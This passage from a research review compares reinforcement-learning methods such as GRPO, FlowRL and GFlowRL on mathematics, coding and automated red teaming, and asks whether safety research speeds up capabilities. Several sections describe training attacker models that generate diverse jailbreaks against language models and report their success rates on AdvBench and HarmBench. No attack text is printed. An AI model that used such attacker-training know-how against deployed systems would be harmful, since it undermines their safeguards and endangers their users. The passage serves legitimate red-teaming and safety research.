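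The group version is also close to GRPO. At the start of training the policy equals the base model, so the rollouts differ only in their rewards. With two correct rollouts out of eight, the loss pushes each correct one up three times as strongly as it pushes each wrong one down. GRPO's advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 have the same ratio. The two algorithms diverge only once the policy has moved away from the base model and the loss begins to pull it back.

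*Stable-GFlowNet* makes two further changes to cope with noisy rewards. It skips pairs whose rewards are almost equal, since the difference may be noise. This loses the comparisons that would directly restore the balance between two equally good prompts, although comparisons with worse prompts still link them indirectly. It also removes the base model's probability from the reward and gives zero reward to any prompt whose least likely tokens are too improbable.

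Removing the base model's probability from the target should make two fluent prompts with equal rewards equally common, even if the base model rarely wrote one of them. That would be useful for red teaming. In mathematics it could be a serious problem, as an entropy bonus could be, because wrong solutions vastly outnumber correct ones.

With these changes, the attacker produced 134 distinct attacks, compared with 17 for an ordinary GFlowNet attacker, and its success rate was 92%. This is direct evidence that better optimization can recover variety that an earlier distribution-matching method lost.

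### One recipe for mathematics, code and attacks

In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether FlowRL's learned $Z$ is useful by replacing it with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. A seven-billion-parameter model averaged 36.19% accuracy on mathematics with the random numbers and 35.61% with the learned network. They conclude that a new network can't learn a complicated quantity in the few hundred steps of fine-tuning, so the policy gets noise either way.

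Noise in $Z$ also does so little harm for a simpler reason. $Z$ depends only on the problem, not on the answer, so an error in it shifts the bracketed term in the loss by the same amount for every rollout of that problem. With fresh rollouts and no division by length, this shift makes individual updates noisier but doesn't change the average update.

With the 32-billion-parameter model, by contrast, random numbers scored 44.7% and the learned network 48.4%, so the network may have contributed something there. Each figure appears to come from a single run, and neither experiment's difference is enough to establish whether the network helps.

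Instability is a stronger reason to drop the network. In FlowRL's public training log, the size of the gradient exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps, while GFlowRL's never exceeded 6.2. GFlowRL estimates $\log Z$ from the group of rollouts, much as Bartoldson and colleagues did, and limits how far the bracketed term, called the flow gap, can be from zero for any rollout. The table gives percentages, and its last two models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

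| | Base model | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 23.0 | 32.5 | 35.6 | 40.9 |
| Mathematics, 32B | 22.7 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 50.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming), one attempt | 30.7 | 32.8 | 37.4 | 38.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, 16 attempts | 49.5 | 52.3 | 56.3 | 58.1 |
| Mathematics, 30B mixture | 74.5 | 75.8 | diverged | 78.3 |
| Mathematics, 235B mixture | 81.3 | 82.4 | diverged | 83.4 |

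FlowRL also failed to converge in red teaming, although its loss came partly from red-teaming work. GFlowRL trained an attacker that spreads its attempt over several messages and succeeded on 82.5% of requests from the AdvBench collection and 79.5% from HarmBench, averaged over three targets. SEMA, an earlier attacker whose code the experiment builds on, reached 80.1% and 75.0%. HarmBench is the better test because most of the AdvBench test requests were probably in the training set. The attacker trained on 418 AdvBench requests, and the test used 520, which is the size of the whole collection.

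GFlowRL runs on all three kinds of task, but how much it improves on GRPO is less certain. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the scores of the base model and one older algorithm match FlowRL's published table to two decimal places, so Liu and colleagues apparently reused those results. FlowRL's experiments used eight rollouts per problem, while GFlowRL's settings list 16, and also filter groups by accuracy and use different sampling at test time. The GRPO baseline also looks weak. It raised the seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 only from 54.5% to 57.1%, whereas GRPO doubled another seven-billion-parameter model's score in the experiments that measured strategy entropy.

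### Where the advantage comes from

GFlowRL's ideal target has the same form as the KL-regularized optimum, so any advantage over GRPO with a suitable KL penalty must come from how training approaches that optimum. The GRPO settings that Liu and colleagues list include no KL penalty, so their comparison mixes the effect of the new loss with the effect of keeping the policy close to the base model. A GRPO run with a KL penalty of matching strength would separate the two effects, but they don't report one.

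In the ablations, limiting the flow gap matters most. Without the limit, accuracy with the seven-billion-parameter model falls from 40.9% to 37.0%, less than a percentage point above FlowRL with random numbers. The limit therefore accounts for most of the lead over FlowRL, and the group estimate of $Z$ contributes little.

Clipping the flow gap may also change what the algorithm does. The paper lists clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.28, written with the symbols it uses for the flow gap. If these limits do apply to the gap, almost every early rollout exceeds them. GFlowRL multiplies the reward by 8, so when two of eight rollouts are correct, the initial gaps are −6 for correct rollouts and +2 for wrong ones. Clipping reduces these to −0.2 and +0.28. The update then depends on little more than whether an answer is right, and it reinforces a correct rollout by the same amount whether its strategy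 is common or rare.

Dividing by length weakens the anchor further. Suppose two 1,000-token solutions began equally likely and one is now 16 times as likely as the other. This imbalance contributes a difference of 2.8 in the original loss but only 0.003 after division by length, while the reward term is 8. According to the appendix, for solutions of a common length $L$, the division multiplies the weight on the reward by $L$. Here, that corresponds to a KL weight of 1/8,000, too small to do much to preserve a strategy that is disappearing.

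Differences in solution length also change the target ratio. If B's solutions have 2,000 tokens and A's have 1,000, the formula in the appendix changes the target from 4:1 to about 1.4:1. Liu and colleagues consider such distortion mild because lengths within a group usually vary only modestly.

They have some evidence that training takes a different path. In a synthetic problem with three separate peaks of reward, GRPO had settled on one peak after 500 steps, while GFlowRL spread its samples over several. FlowRL's samples were still close to uniform, with or without a learned $Z$. But Nicolicioiu and colleagues' toy problem showed that GRPO can keep two groups of answers if it has a positive KL penalty, so this experiment also needs a comparison with GRPO trained with that penalty.

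### Did the models produce more varied solutions?

The only direct measure of diversity in GFlowRL's experiments is a score from 1 to 5 that a language model assigned to sets of 16 solutions to the same mathematics problem. PPO scored 1.15, GRPO 1.21, FlowRL 2.64 and GFlowRL 3.93. This large difference fits the claim that distribution matching preserves variety.

The scores don't include one for the base model, however, so we can't tell whether GFlowRL kept the base model's variety or only lost less of it than GRPO did. The judge also rated all 16 solutions, right and wrong, so a set with three sound methods could score about the same as a set with one sound method and many kinds of mistake. Counting strategies among only the correct solutions, as Moussa and colleagues did for SQL, would distinguish these two sets.

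Results over several attempts give some support. On LiveCodeBench, GFlowRL solved 58.1% of problems within 16 attempts, 5.7 points more than GRPO. Its lead with one attempt was 5.9 points, so the gain looks more like a general improvement than a specific gain in coverage. Both methods beat the base model at 16 attempts, so GRPO showed no narrowing at this number of samples for GFlowRL to prevent.

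The difference is larger against DeepCoder, another group's model that started from the same 14-billion-parameter base and trained with a version of GRPO. On 408 competition problems with 16 attempts each, GFlowRL's model solved 108 that DeepCoder missed, and DeepCoder solved two that GFlowRL's model missed. But in one printed example DeepCoder never produced a program, and in others the excerpt from its answer shows unfinished working. GFlowRL's model may have solved many of the extra problems because it finished its answers in time, which is useful but has little to do with variety.

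For red teaming, Liu and colleagues report only success rates, which an attacker could match by using one trick on every request. This omission is odd because the main reason to use distribution matching there is to get a varied set of attacks. The evidence that one algorithm works on both tasks is therefore good for success but weak for diversity.

### Which field had the ideas first

The methods are older than their use in red teaming. Hong and colleagues write that they borrow their novelty rewards from research on curiosity in reinforcement learning, which developed them largely on video games. They trace entropy bonuses to robotics and games. MAP-Elites comes from evolutionary robotics, where Mouret and Clune described it in 2015. GFlowNets came from work on generating structured objects, and researchers applied them to chains of thought in language models before anyone used them for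 red teaming.

Red teaming adapted some of these methods to text, and the clearest example of work that uses those adaptations is *DéjàQ*, the archive of mathematics problems. It credits Rainbow Teaming for using MAP-Elites with rewriting by a language model, and for the similarity filter. Three of *DéjàQ*'s six authors, Andrei Lupu, Tim Rocktäschel and Jakob Foerster, also worked on Rainbow Teaming.

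*DéjàQ* takes its idea of changing the training data along with the model from ACCEL, a 2022 method that evolves environments for learning agents. ACCEL's lead author, Jack Parker-Holder, later worked on Rainbow Teaming. A group of researchers interested in open-ended learning seems to have carried that field's methods into red teaming and then into mathematics, so even here the methods did not simply move from safety to capability.

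In FlowRL, Zhu and colleagues also cite Lee and colleagues' attacker as the source for multiplying the reward by 15 and for estimating $Z$ with a network, although the attacker paper describes $Z$ as a single learnable number. Zhu and colleagues cite that paper again, with two others, for including the base model's probability in the reward.

EliteReplay draws much less on red teaming. Moussa and colleagues cite Rainbow Teaming once, alongside three other papers that use language models to propose variations, including FunSearch, which searches for programs, and a method for creative writing. They cite no other work on red teaming. They credit MAP-Elites to Mouret and Clune and cite several papers from 2018 to 2022 that had already combined such archives with reinforcement learning. They could probably have built EliteReplay without Rainbow Teaming.

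GFlowRL cites neither the attacker paper by Lee and colleagues nor the one by Bartoldson and colleagues, but it builds on FlowRL, which cites both. Counting only direct citations would miss this connection.

### Does this safety work advance capabilities?

Red teaming is safety work, so if its methods make models better at mathematics and programming, some of that work has also advanced capabilities. How much it has advanced them depends on what red teaming contributed to the methods.

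Red teamers found novelty rewards, archives and distribution matching in earlier work, where reasoning researchers could have found them too. If red teaming had invented these methods, reasoning researchers might have gone without them for years. Red-teaming research would then have had a large effect on capabilities, and there would be a real argument for caution about publishing such methods.

Adapting a method to language models has a smaller effect, because it saves other people time. The strongest argument that this matters is that adaptation is often much of the work. MAP-Elites had been public for nine years when Rainbow Teaming showed how to use it on prompts. *DéjàQ* then reused several of Rainbow Teaming's components together, including the rewriting by a language model that seems to explain *DéjàQ*'s gains.

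However, other people were making the same adaptation. Researchers had combined language models with evolutionary search before Rainbow Teaming, and GFlowNet training of language models began with reasoning. The specific choices that FlowRL credits to red teaming have also held up poorly. GFlowRL drops the network for $Z$, and when Liu and colleagues tried five multipliers for the reward, the inherited value of 15 gave the lowest accuracy, 36.4% compared with 38.2% for the best value. Red teaming may have saved reasoning researchers some months on these projects, but probably not more.

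Reuse of code would matter least, since a competent team can rewrite a training loop. There is little sign that code passed from red teaming to reasoning. FlowRL's scripts build on verl, a general training library, not on the code Lee and colleagues released. GFlowRL uses SEMA's attack code for its red-teaming experiment, but the core of its training comes from tools for mathematics and programming. In that project, a method developed for reasoning later improved an attacker.

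Red teaming took curiosity rewards, archives and GFlowNets from capabilities research, and safety has benefited. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model to refuse the attacks they had found, it also resisted attacks from other trained attackers and performed no worse on other tasks. Withholding red-teaming methods to slow progress in reasoning would give up benefits like this one and, on present evidence, delay that progress only briefly.
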